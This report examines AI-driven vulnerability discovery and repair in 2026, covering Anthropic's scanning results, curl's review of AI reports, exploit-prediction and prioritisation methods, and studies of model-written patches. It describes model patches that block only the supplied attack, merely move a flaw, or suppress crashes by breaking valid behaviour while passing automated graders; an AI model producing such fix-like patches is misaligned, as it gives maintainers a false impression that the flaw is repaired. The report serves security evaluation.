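Scanners can often recognise a known flaw from a file's version number, but the client may still not know what to do about it. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, a collection of his blog posts, Stenberg (2026) describes a call with a large US power infrastructure company whose scanner had flagged an old copy of curl's library on a Windows machine. The company asked the curl team to upgrade it, but Stenberg had to refuse because another application had installed the file and only that application's maker could replace it safely.

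Testing is also riskier on a live network. An agent can crash its own copy of a program without hurting anyone, but a crash on a hospital's network could interrupt care. Unit 42's consultants direct the models and check what they find, and a service of this kind would be hard to run without such consultants.

### How many findings were real

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had 23,019 candidate findings from more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6 percent) were real and that 1,094 (62.4 percent) were both real and of high or critical severity.

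Anthropic used the second rate to project how many serious flaws the whole group contained:

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

The projection assumes that the 4,450 unchecked candidates are as likely to be real and serious as the checked ones. That would be reasonable if the firms had checked a random sample, but a team with thousands of candidates might well start with the most convincing. If only 40 percent of the unchecked candidates were real and serious, the total would be 1,094 + (0.4 × 4,450), or about 2,870, which is about a quarter fewer than the projection.

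By 2 November the list had grown to 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 percent, the rate Anthropic now reports. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that this rate is based on only about 17 percent of the candidates.

Cloudflare used an AI model to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team considers the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but Anthropic gives no figure for either. The 2,000 findings are probably more reliable than a raw list of candidates, because Cloudflare knows the code well and put every flaw through its normal process for checking and repair.

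Palo Alto Networks also began with its own products. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the company found 75 flaws, more than seven times its usual monthly number, after it started using models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The company then turned to outside code, and in two months NOVA scanned 3,915 open-source projects and produced 14,090 findings that Unit 42 calls confirmed.

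"Confirmed" here mostly means that NOVA's own automated checks reproduced the problem. This is better evidence than a model's report alone, but a program can misbehave in a test without being insecure in normal use, and a project's maintainers might disagree with many of the findings.

The total may also count some mistakes several times. Unit 42 reports 1,280 flaws in packages that other programs use, plus 4,141 cases in which an application could reach one of those flaws through its own code. NOVA had a working proof of concept for 2,776 of those cases. If the total of 14,090 includes all 4,141 cases, which is unclear, the number of separate mistakes is closer to 10,000.

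OSS-Fuzz, an older automated service that feeds programs unusual input until they crash, helped find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects between 2016 and August 2023. NOVA's two-month total is larger, but the OSS-Fuzz total counts repaired flaws.

NOVA also found different kinds of flaws than older tools, which look for crashes. Only 4 percent of its findings were memory and calculation errors, which those tools are good at finding. Many of the others were logic mistakes, such as failing to check whether a user may open a file. Such a mistake doesn't make the program crash, so the older tools have little to detect.

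### The same kind of findings at curl

Few projects have checked AI findings as openly as curl, the data-transfer tool. In May, a person with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's code, about 178,000 lines, and sent the team a report of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team spent several hours reviewing them and found one real vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives about shortcomings already described in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug.

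Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. However, curl was a difficult test because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes there in the previous eight to ten months, and they had found the easier bugs first. Stenberg also thought that AI tools in general were much better than older code analysers, and that any project that had never used AI tools would probably find a huge number of flaws with them.

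In November curl received a much larger set of reports from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects that sign up. On 9 November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 34 published reports. The curl team had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to decide on nine.

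The team has since reached an initial verdict on all 45. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 were ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, and its proposed patch would have created the flaw it described.

| Findings | Checked | Checked by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May, rated high or critical by the model | 1,752 of 6,202 | Outside firms, a few by Anthropic | 90.6% real; 62.4% real and high or critical |
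| Anthropic, November, all severities | 6,376 of 37,966 | Outside firms | 94.2% real |
| curl, May | 5 of 5 | curl's maintainers | 1 vulnerability, 1 ordinary bug |
| curl, November | 45 of 45 | curl's maintainers | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs |

### What counts as a true positive

The success rate for the November set depends on what counts as a success. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 percent) identified a real problem, but curl accepted only five (11 percent) as vulnerabilities. The 91 percent figure is close to Anthropic's 94.2 percent, and different definitions probably explain much of the gap between them.

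Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the true-positive rate as the share of firm-reviewed findings that the firms confirmed as real, "including duplicates and 'won't fix' findings". A maintainer may decline to fix a real bug because it is in code that users rarely reach, or because the project never promised to protect against that kind of attack. Anthropic counts these bugs as true positives because the firms judge each finding before the maintainers see the report.

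Suppose the firms check 100 findings and confirm 94. If 14 of those repeat another finding, 80 separate bugs remain. If the maintainers consider half of them ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities, 40 vulnerabilities remain. The true-positive rate is still correctly reported as 94 percent, because it counts every confirmed finding, including duplicates and ordinary bugs.

The rate rose to 94.2 percent while Anthropic marked more than 1,600 findings as duplicates and withdrew another 419. On Anthropic's ledger, a "duplicate" is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Two reports of one real bug are both true positives, so duplicates can increase without lowering the rate. VulnCheck found this combination odd and interpreted the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. But if a finding repeats an issue somebody else already knew about,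 Anthropic lists it as "withdrawn", together with retracted findings and entries it replaced after an edit.

VulnCheck is right that the rate is a poor measure of how useful the reports are to maintainers. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 findings the firms confirmed had reached maintainers by 2 November, so the people who know the code best hadn't yet judged most of them. Anthropic warns that a firm may have confirmed a finding by mistake, and calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure.

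The curl results don't directly test the outside firms either. OSS Scanner sends reports to maintainers without the firms' check, and curl has recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability. Even so, 80 percent of the November reports were ordinary bugs, against an average of about 43 percent for reports earlier in the year. Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but far too eager to call a bug a vulnerability. (The model didn't exaggerate their severity much, as it had rated 44 of the 45 low.)

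An AI tool can find a very valuable flaw even if few of its reports are accepted. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a flaw in curl that could, under difficult conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. curl's developers rated its severity as high, as they had done for only two other flaws since 2021, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. One report like that may justify the time spent on many trivial ones, at least for a project with enough people to read them all.

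### Whether attackers have fewer flaws left to find

This effort is based on the idea that each flaw a defender finds leaves one fewer for an attacker. Researchers were arguing about that idea more than twenty years ago.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, security researcher Eric Rescorla used the available data to question whether finding flaws makes software safer. He couldn't rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for many years. If a program has that many flaws, removing a few hardly affects an attacker's chance of finding another. Publishing each fix also reveals a flaw that attackers might never have discovered, so the search could even do harm.

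The argument depends heavily on how often two people find the same flaw independently. When Rescorla (2004) defended it on a mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, others were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) studied seven and a half years of the OpenBSD operating system for signs that the supply of vulnerabilities runs down. Of the reported vulnerabilities, 62 percent were already in the code when the study began, and they found strong statistical evidence that the rate of reports about this old code was falling. The decline was slower than Ozment had estimated in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine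 years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Both became less vulnerable with time, though newer developers didn't necessarily write more secure code.

Reports can also fall because the remaining flaws are too hard for the tools of the time to find. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic announced in April 2026 dates from about 1999, so it was probably already there when Ozment and Schechter were counting. They found at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code added or changed in each OpenBSD version. The curl project confirmed 81 vulnerabilities between January and November 2026 in about 176,000 lines, or roughly 0.46 per thousand. The two projects count differently, but a gap this large suggests that the searches of the early 2000s missed many flaws.

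Duplicate reports give another way to estimate how many flaws a program has, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose two people each find 100 flaws in the same program. If 50 are the same, the program has roughly 100 × 100 / 50, or 200, flaws that such people can find. If only one is the same, the estimate is 10,000. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice some are much easier, so the two people find more of the same flaws and the estimate is too low.

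In 2026, different people often reported the same flaws in heavily examined software. Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), wrote that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct (quoted in Willison, 2026). Every day, he wrote, two people using perhaps slightly different tools reported the same bug, which had never happened before. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, complained of "enormous duplication", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. According to the kernel's new documentation, when a bug is found with AI, several researchers often find it on the same day.

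As a result, the kernel project changed its rules to treat flaws found with AI tools as already public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. Torvalds reasoned that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret". If several honest researchers find a flaw in one day, an attacker with the same tools can presumably find it too.

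By contrast, Unit 42's results seem to show that independent rediscovery is rare. Only 85 of its 14,090 findings, or 0.6 percent, matched a publicly known vulnerability. Most of those became public two to eight weeks after Unit 42 found them, so other people were evidently searching some of the same code. But the comparison can't include flaws that others have found and not yet published. Many of the 3,915 projects are small packages that few researchers examine, whereas thousands of people are interested in the Linux kernel. Independent rediscovery is therefore probably common in popular software and much rarer elsewhere.

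This weakens Rescorla's argument as it applies to the most important software. If attackers are likely to find the same flaws, repairing them first has a clear benefit, even if many others remain. It is less certain whether the supply of flaws is running down. In May, Stenberg saw each new tool find less in curl, as one would expect if the supply were shrinking, and noted that AI tools find familiar kinds of errors. Yet curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the serious one. Better tools find flaws that earlier ones couldn't, and developers keep adding new code. Repairs can also introduce flaws. When Cloudflare let a model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else.

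Delay is also riskier because others can find the same flaws. By November, more than 31,000 of Anthropic's candidate flaws still needed checking by outside firms, and the firms had confirmed many others that nobody had had time to report.

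## How findings are ranked for repair

An organisation with more flaws than it can repair has to decide which ones to leave open. VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed on Anthropic's public ledger by 2 November, only 15 more than in early September. Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings over the same period. In *Project QuiltWorks and the Next Phase of Threat Exposure Management*, Kunapuli (2026) writes for the QuiltWorks member Kroll that many organisations already have more known flaws in their own systems than they can repair.

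Suppose a hospital has 5,000 known flaws, of which attackers will eventually use 50, and it can repair 200 a month. If it picks flaws at random, its first month of work removes about two of the 50. If a good ranking puts half of the 50 among the first 200, the same work removes 25.

### Severity scores

Many organisations have ranked flaws by CVSS, the 0 to 10 severity score, and repaired everything at 7.0 or above. Empirical Security (2026), which builds a competing scoring model, points out that this rule can cover more than half of all published flaws and that attackers use only a small fraction of those.

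Severity is still somewhat useful for deciding which flaws to repair first. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) reports from Microsoft's data that attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact flaws. Attackers evidently prefer severe flaws, but there are far more of them than attackers need.

AI findings also raise the problem of who assigns the rating. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck examined the findings on Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. The ledger leaves out the individual CVSS metrics behind Claude's ratings, so it's hard to tell where the two sides disagreed.

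Selection probably explains part of the gap. If Anthropic first reported the findings that looked worst, the set would include many that Claude had overrated, and almost any second reviewer would have lowered some of the ratings. At curl, where the scanner sent all its findings, the model rated almost all of them low. But the outside firms that checked Anthropic's findings in May also lowered nearly a third of the model's high and critical ratings on flaws they confirmed as real. A client should probably treat a model's "high" rating as a reason to look at a flaw soon, and have a person rate it before changing the repair schedule.

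### Flaws that attackers already use

The most direct evidence that a flaw is dangerous is that somebody has already used it in an attack. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, keeps a public list of such flaws called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. VulnCheck keeps a longer list.

The two lists differ a lot. VulnCheck runs decoys, which are real machines with unpatched software, and watches how attackers exploit them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck saw attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. CISA had listed only 12 of them, so a hospital that relied on CISA's list alone would have missed the other 49.

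A longer list also contains more flaws that a given organisation can ignore. A third of the flaws VulnCheck added in that period were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and most of those were in WordPress plugins. A company can ignore these flaws if it knows that none of its websites use such software.

Both lists record attacks that have already happened. For 23 percent of the flaws VulnCheck added, evidence showed exploitation on or before the day the flaw entered the CVE catalogue, so the warning came too late for some victims. Neither list helps with a flaw that a QuiltWorks scan finds in a client's own code, because nobody outside the client knows about it.

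### Predicting the next attack

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a free, public attempt to estimate which flaws attackers will use next. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes it, and Empirical Security builds the model. SANS Internet Storm Center gives the definition as a conditional probability:

EPSS = P(exploitation within 30 days | the CVE is published)

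The model takes in about 1,400 signals a day, including whether anyone has published code that exploits the flaw, and learns which signals have preceded attacks.

EPSS also gives a percentile, which people easily confuse with the probability. In an example from GitHub (2024), a flaw with a score of 90.534 percent at the 95th percentile has about a 91 percent chance of being exploited in the next 30 days and is more likely to be exploited than 95 percent of other flaws. Empirical Security estimates that only about 1 in 40 published flaws is ever exploited, so a flaw can rank above 90 percent of the others and still be unlikely to be attacked.

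A flaw with a low chance of exploitation over the next 30 days may still be too risky to leave open for a year. If the chance is 2 percent each month and stays the same, the chance over twelve months is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent.

EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw somewhere in the world, not at a particular hospital, which may not run the software. It also only covers flaws with a CVE number, so it can't score a leaked password or a mistake in the hospital's own booking system.

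Within those limits, it seems to work fairly well. Empirical Security tested versions 4 and 5 on the same data, using a measure on which random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Version 4 scored 0.514, and version 5, released in May 2026, scored 0.633. The company was testing its own product, but the published score gives a baseline for judging the next version.

### Whether an attacker can get there, and what they would find

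Two inputs to the ranking depend on the organisation. One is reachability, meaning whether an attacker can get to the flaw from the internet or from another machine inside the network. The other is the value of the affected system, including the cost of losing it for a week.

US federal agencies must now consider reachability when ranking flaws. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that ranks flaws by four factors: whether the system can be reached from the public internet, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, agencies no longer have to use CVSS for ranking. They must repair flaws with the worst combinations of factors within three days, but can leave some low-risk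 flaws until a system's next major upgrade. The deadlines apply in every case from about 7 December 2026.

The agency has to determine the first factor, whether a system is exposed, for itself. Synack's *BOD 26-04 Makes Exploitability the Priority Signal* warns that wrongly marking a system as "not exposed" can extend a three-day deadline to 60 days. Whether attackers can automate an exploit is also an imperfect guide. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, found that attackers can't fully automate 61 percent of the flaws they actively exploit, so a team that repaired only the automatable ones would miss most of the flaws in use.

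The directive doesn't consider how much a system is worth to its owner, so it treats total control of a cafeteria menu screen the same as total control of a payroll server. Valuing systems is slow because it means asking the people who run them, and they disagree. Kunapuli cites a Kroll survey in which 36 percent of organisations admitted to gaps in how they prioritise threats. The leading cause, cited by 51 percent, was that people were willing to accept different amounts of risk.

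### Four flaws in one hospital

A simple way to combine these inputs is to multiply them:

expected yearly loss = chance of an attack × chance the attacker can reach the flaw × loss if the attack succeeds

The numbers below are invented. The chance of an attack is the hospital's own estimate for one year. The hospital can use an EPSS score to help make that estimate, but not as a substitute for it.

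| Where the flaw is | CVSS | Chance of attack | Reachability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-test machine, off the network | 9.8 | 5% | 2% | $500,000 | $500 |
| Patient database, internal | 8.8 | 10% | 10% | $4,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Remote-access gateway | 7.5 | 20% | 90% | $2,000,000 | $360,000 |
| Appointment website | 6.5 | 30% | 100% | $200,000 | $60,000 |

If the hospital ranked the flaws by CVSS score, it would start with the blood-test machine and work down the table. Ranking by expected loss puts the gateway first, followed by the website, the database and then the blood-test machine, even though the last has the highest CVSS score. Ranking by chance of attack alone would put the website first, although a break-in there costs the least.

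The estimates can be rough. If the real chance of an attack on the gateway were 5 percent instead of 20, its expected loss would be $90,000 and it would still come first. Reachability needs the most careful checking. If a technician has connected the blood-test machine to the network for remote maintenance and its reachability is really 90 percent, its expected loss rises from $500 to $22,500.

The ranking also depends on how long each repair takes. If the gateway takes 40 hours to repair and the website takes two, the hospital should probably repair the website first. That removes $60,000 of expected loss and delays the gateway repair by two hours, which costs about $80.

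### Breaking a step that several attacks share

The table treats each flaw separately, but an intruder usually needs several steps to reach anything valuable. Attack-path analysis maps the possible sequences, for example from the gateway to an office computer to the patient database.

Suppose intruders can enter our hospital in three ways. Each year there is an 18 percent chance that they come through the gateway (20 percent times 90 percent), an 8 percent chance that they use a supplier's stolen login, and a 6 percent chance that they get in with a malicious email. Once inside, they can take the patient records because one administrator password opens every server. These add up to a 32 percent chance of losing the records, which is slightly too high because two break-ins could happen in the same year.

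Repairing the gateway flaw, the worst in the table, cuts the chance to 14 percent. Giving each server its own password cuts it to about 3 percent, assuming this stops nine out of ten intruders. The shared password isn't in the table because it has no CVE number or CVSS score.

The hospital should still repair the gateway, because an intruder who can't open the database may be able to lock other files. The analysis could also be wrong if the map is incomplete. An unrecorded server with its own connection to the database would be a fourth way in, and the new passwords might not block that route.

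AI probably makes this kind of analysis more important. If attackers get models that combine small flaws as well as Mythos Preview does, a defender who ranks flaws for repair by their individual severity will leave open the small ones these attacks need.

### What a low exploited share means

The usual argument for ranking is that attackers exploit very few flaws. Cornelißen cites VulnCheck's 2026 figure of about 1.4 percent, based on 1,363 exploited flaws by mid-November and roughly 100,000 new CVEs.

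VulnCheck calculates the figure by dividing the number of flaws it added to its exploited list in a period by the number of CVEs published in the same period. Some of the added flaws are years old, so the figure isn't exactly the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have used. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker of exploitation, doesn't divide one by the other, because the number of CVEs grew partly when more organisations gained the right to issue them. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives a more direct figure for 2025, reporting that attackers had exploited 422 of that year's more than 40,000 new flaws.

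So far, attackers don't seem unusually drawn to the flaws that AI tools find. By mid-2026, Garrity had checked 1,061 AI-assisted discoveries against VulnCheck's list and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. At the 2025 rate, the number would have been four or five, but with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance.

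Garrity concludes that the danger has been real but modest and that the laboratories overhyped it. He is right that the predicted flood of attacks hadn't arrived by July. But the low share is weaker evidence about the future, and even weaker evidence that the repairs were unnecessary.

Disclosure and repair may keep the share of flaws that are exploited low. If a browser maker fixes a flaw and most users receive the update within days, attackers have little reason to build an exploit, and the flaw is counted as never exploited. Many flaws would have stayed unexploited even without repair, because attackers need only a few good ways in. The exploited share doesn't distinguish between these two groups. It also leaves out tens of thousands of Anthropic's findings that are still private, which attackers could exploit only by finding them independently.

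Lists of exploited flaws also lag behind publication. Garrity puts the median delay between a flaw's publication and evidence of its exploitation at 80 days in the first half of 2026, so many of the flaws published in October will not appear on such a list until 2027, if they ever do. This delay may partly explain why Empirical Security's long-run estimate of the share of flaws exploited, 2.5 percent, is well above the 1 percent for 2025.

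Because the total number of flaws is growing, a steady share exploited also means more exploited flaws. In late July, The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reported that CISA's catalogue showed no rise in exploitation, but it now does. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by 27 November, 45 percent more than the 224 it gives for 2025. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a narrower count by Google's researchers rose from an average of 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026.

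The rise appears even sharper in VulnCheck's counts. It had counted 495 newly exploited flaws by the end of June, about 80 a month. Reaching 1,363 by mid-November would take nearly 200 a month from July. Some of that increase may come from how flaws are recorded, because Zero Day Clock, which merges VulnCheck's list with several others, listed only 674 after eight months.

Cheaper exploits could increase the share of flaws that attackers exploit. Suppose a flaw in a program used by a few dozen small firms would earn an attacker $20,000. The attacker would lose money by paying $50,000 for skilled labour to write the exploit, but would profit if an AI model could write it for $500. AI may already be making exploits of patched flaws cheaper. Google's researchers also found that half of the flaws they considered likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine,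 against 26 percent of other flaws. They attribute much of this kind of difference to researchers pointing their tools at important software. EPSS is trained on past attacks, so it would probably underestimate a rise in exploitation until its training data included the new attacks.

The low share of flaws that attackers exploit is still useful to a hospital planning next month's repairs, because it means most flaws can wait. But the hospital shouldn't assume that attackers will ignore the same flaws next year as they did last year.

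### Whether QuiltWorks ranks flaws better

CrowdStrike promises QuiltWorks clients a ranking that goes "beyond CVSS scores". Its specialists are supposed to use Falcon's data on attacker activity and an analysis of attack paths.

These are sensible inputs, but it is easy to do better than CVSS. EPSS and the exploited lists are free, and CISA has published a method that uses no CVSS score. CrowdStrike describes EPSS on its website as a way for security teams to patch smarter. A client should ask how much better the paid ranking is than EPSS, an exploited list and the client's own record of which systems face the internet.

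CrowdStrike's ranking could well be better than EPSS's. CrowdStrike sees attacks on many clients' machines, so it may know that a particular gang has started attacking hospitals through one brand of gateway, which a worldwide score can't show. Its specialists can also rank the flaws that a scan finds in a client's own code, which EPSS doesn't score. This is probably the best reason to pay for the service.

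The insurers' contribution is harder to judge. Their records of what past break-ins cost could improve the loss estimates in the hospital's table, which neither CVSS nor EPSS covers. But an insurer pays nothing for losses below the retention or for those the policy excludes, so a ranking built on claims data could put too little weight on small, frequent incidents and on harm that no policy pays for, such as cancelled operations.

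CrowdStrike makes the claim in its launch announcement without giving any test results, and Kunapuli's account of the same method for Kroll includes none either. CrowdStrike could test the claim without much difficulty by saving each client's ranking, waiting six months, and counting how many of the flaws that attackers tried to use in that time had been in the top 5 percent. It could do the same with a ranking by EPSS and publish both results. It would have to count attempted attacks rather than successful ones, because clients repair the top-ranked flaws first, which can stop attacks on those flaws from succeeding and make a good ranking look inaccurate.

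## How flaws are repaired, and why repair lags behind discovery

The hospital starts with its appointment website, which should take two hours to repair. Suppose the flaw lets a logged-in patient open another patient's appointment letter by changing a number in the web address.

A developer first reproduces the flaw on a copy of the site, using one test account to open a letter that belongs to another. Without this step, nobody can tell later whether the repair worked. The developer then looks for the cause and finds that the page checks whether the visitor is logged in but not whose letter it is.

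The quickest fix is to add the missing check to that page. But the phone app and the print button may fetch letters through the same unprotected function, so it is better to add the check to the function itself.

Next, the developer repeats the attack through the page, the app and the print button. The developer also confirms that patients can still open their own letters and receptionists can open everyone's, because a fix that blocked all access would stop the attack but make the site useless. A second developer reviews the change, and the hospital releases it, ideally with a quick way to restore the old version.

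Meta (2025) describes a similar sequence for flaws that make a program crash and points out that a language model can attempt every step. An early Google system of this kind fixed 15 percent of the crashes in its test set.

### What an integrator can repair

The hospital owns the website's code, so an integrator such as Infosys can do nearly all of this work if the hospital gives it access and approves the release. The integrator can do less with software that others own.

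| Step | Hospital's own website | Open-source library | Commercial product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator, on a test copy |
| Find the cause | Integrator | Integrator | Usually only the vendor |
| Write the change | Integrator | Integrator can propose one | Vendor |
| Test the change | Integrator | Integrator and maintainers | Vendor |
| Review it | Hospital's developers | Maintainers | Vendor |
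| Release it | Hospital | Maintainers | Vendor |

With an open-source library, the integrator can also repair a private copy and install it at the hospital. This protects the hospital quickly, but the repair has to be reapplied each time the maintainers release a new version, and everyone else who uses the library stays exposed. With a commercial product, the integrator can usually only report the flaw, block the attack by other means and wait for the vendor to fix it.

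### The FLAWED study

If AI models could repair software reliably, the shortage of people would matter much less. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tests whether they can. The acronym stands for "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects". The three ran the test for Off-by-1 Labs, the security research team of the password-manager company 1Password.

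They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5, each with the looser safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI offer to approved security professionals. The models had to repair six serious flaws, in Google Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim, the messaging software Apache ActiveMQ, and two AI tools, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the real fixes in training. The team chose flaws whose fixes involved several files, functions or paths through the code.

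The models worked in three ways: writing a patch in a single attempt, revising it with the help of an automated check, or exploring the code freely. For each flaw, the team wrote nine prompts that differed in style and in how accurate their information was. The models made 20 attempts at every combination:

2 models × 6 flaws × 3 ways of working × 9 prompts × 20 attempts = 6,480 patches

The team excluded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the real fix. Both models then graded each remaining patch, and the team averaged their grades. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and made no mistaken changes to the program's behaviour.

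1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that 26.0 percent of the LLMs' patches succeeded. Another 20.1 percent closed the flaw but wrongly changed something else, for instance by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The remaining 53.9 percent left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. The team had expected a success rate above 67 percent.

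Many of the failed patches blocked the route used in the example attack but missed another route to the same flaw, as the hospital's developer would have done by repairing only the web page. More than a third of the patches that did close the flaw were fragile. Spring AI, for example, passed users' text to a component that could run commands. The proper repair was to replace that component with a restricted one, but the models often filtered out certain dangerous characters instead. An attacker who could write the command without those characters might still get through.

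Accurate prompts raised the success rate, but most attempts still failed. The rate was 31 percent when the prompt correctly described the flaw and the right fix, and 15 percent when it was wrong about the cause or the fix. A scanner can find a real flaw and still misidentify its cause, which is a problem for any service that passes findings directly from one model to another.

By 1Password's figures, each attempt at a patch cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Opus, including automated grading. At one success in four attempts, a good patch costs roughly $10. These figures exclude the larger expense of finding out which of the four patches is good.

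### How far to trust the 26 percent

*Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, describes a sharply critical review of the study by the security firm Trail of Bits. The reviewers found that some prompts specified the wrong fix or prohibited testing, and that the models ran at their default reasoning settings, which were below the highest available. They also found that 2,634 of the 3,067 patches (86 percent) blocked the attack supplied with the task.

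Wheeler and the reviewers both acknowledge that blocking one attack is a much lower standard than repairing the flaw. Trail of Bits also had a stake in the argument, because it was working with OpenAI to repair open-source software and the 1Password paper criticised two patches from that project. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, adds that the 1Password paper's authors previously worked for Trail of Bits. She objects that the paper claimed there was very little earlier research and ignored obvious examples, such as Meta's.

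The complaint about bad prompts is only partly fair, because 1Password wanted to see what happens when developers give a model wrong information. Still, the bad prompts make 26 percent a poor estimate of what a careful team would achieve.

The grading is a more serious problem. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), an angry blog post that draws on the paper's later pages, points out that the automated grades matched the researchers' human review only 65.9 percent of the time. For the Linux flaw, the graders treated the maintainers' first fix as the correct answer, although it contained a small mistake that the maintainers corrected in the next change. The models made the same mistake in 248 of 783 patches, and the graders caught it in 24 of them. In Chrome, about 40 percent of the patches that used the right general design only moved the flaw elsewhere, and the graders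 passed many of those too.

Both errors made the models look better than they were, so correcting them would lower the success rate for those two flaws. The blog post's case for rejecting the study over these errors is therefore less persuasive than its objection that the study lacks a human comparison. The kernel's maintainers got their own first fix slightly wrong, and nobody knows how often skilled programmers would have passed this test on their first attempt.

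The study also doesn't cover the strongest models. It left out Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, and it predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

### Other tests of AI repairs

Other researchers have tested more typical flaws and had better results. In May, a developer who publishes as giovannigatti (2026) gave five models 20 real flaws to fix. The best, GPT-5.5, fixed half of them, or 60 percent under the most favourable conditions. The developer later found that five of the tests had rejected valid repairs, and correcting those tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points.

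Wheeler also describes PatchBench, a September study of 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. PatchBench checked whether each patch repaired the flaw itself, not just the one example of it, and left the program working. The best agent repaired 59 percent of the flaws, and 67 were not repaired by any agent.

*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an October study from Northwestern University that shows why the standard for judging a patch matters. The researchers collected the tests that maintainers had written for the real fixes to 112 flaws in 84 open-source projects. The newest Claude model they tried stopped the program from crashing about 90 percent of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61 percent of the time. In the programming language PHP, one patch stopped the crash by returning an error whenever the input looked unusual, which also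 broke calls that PHP is supposed to handle.

| Test | Flaws | What counted as a repair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAWED | 6, all complex | Every known attack path closed, behaviour intact | 26% on average |
| Trail of Bits' recount | The same 6 | Supplied attack blocked | 86% |
| giovannigatti | 20 | Security tests passed | 50% for the best model |
| PatchBench | 213 | Flaw itself repaired, program still works | 59% for the best agent |
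| Northwestern | 112 | Crash stopped | About 90% for the newest model |
| Northwestern | 112 | Maintainers' tests passed | About 61% for the newest model |

The better models of mid-2026 properly repaired ordinary flaws a little more than half the time. Today's models may well do better. Tools can also improve without a better model. At Northwestern, telling the agent how to build and test the program raised its success rate on C and C++ flaws by 20 percentage points.

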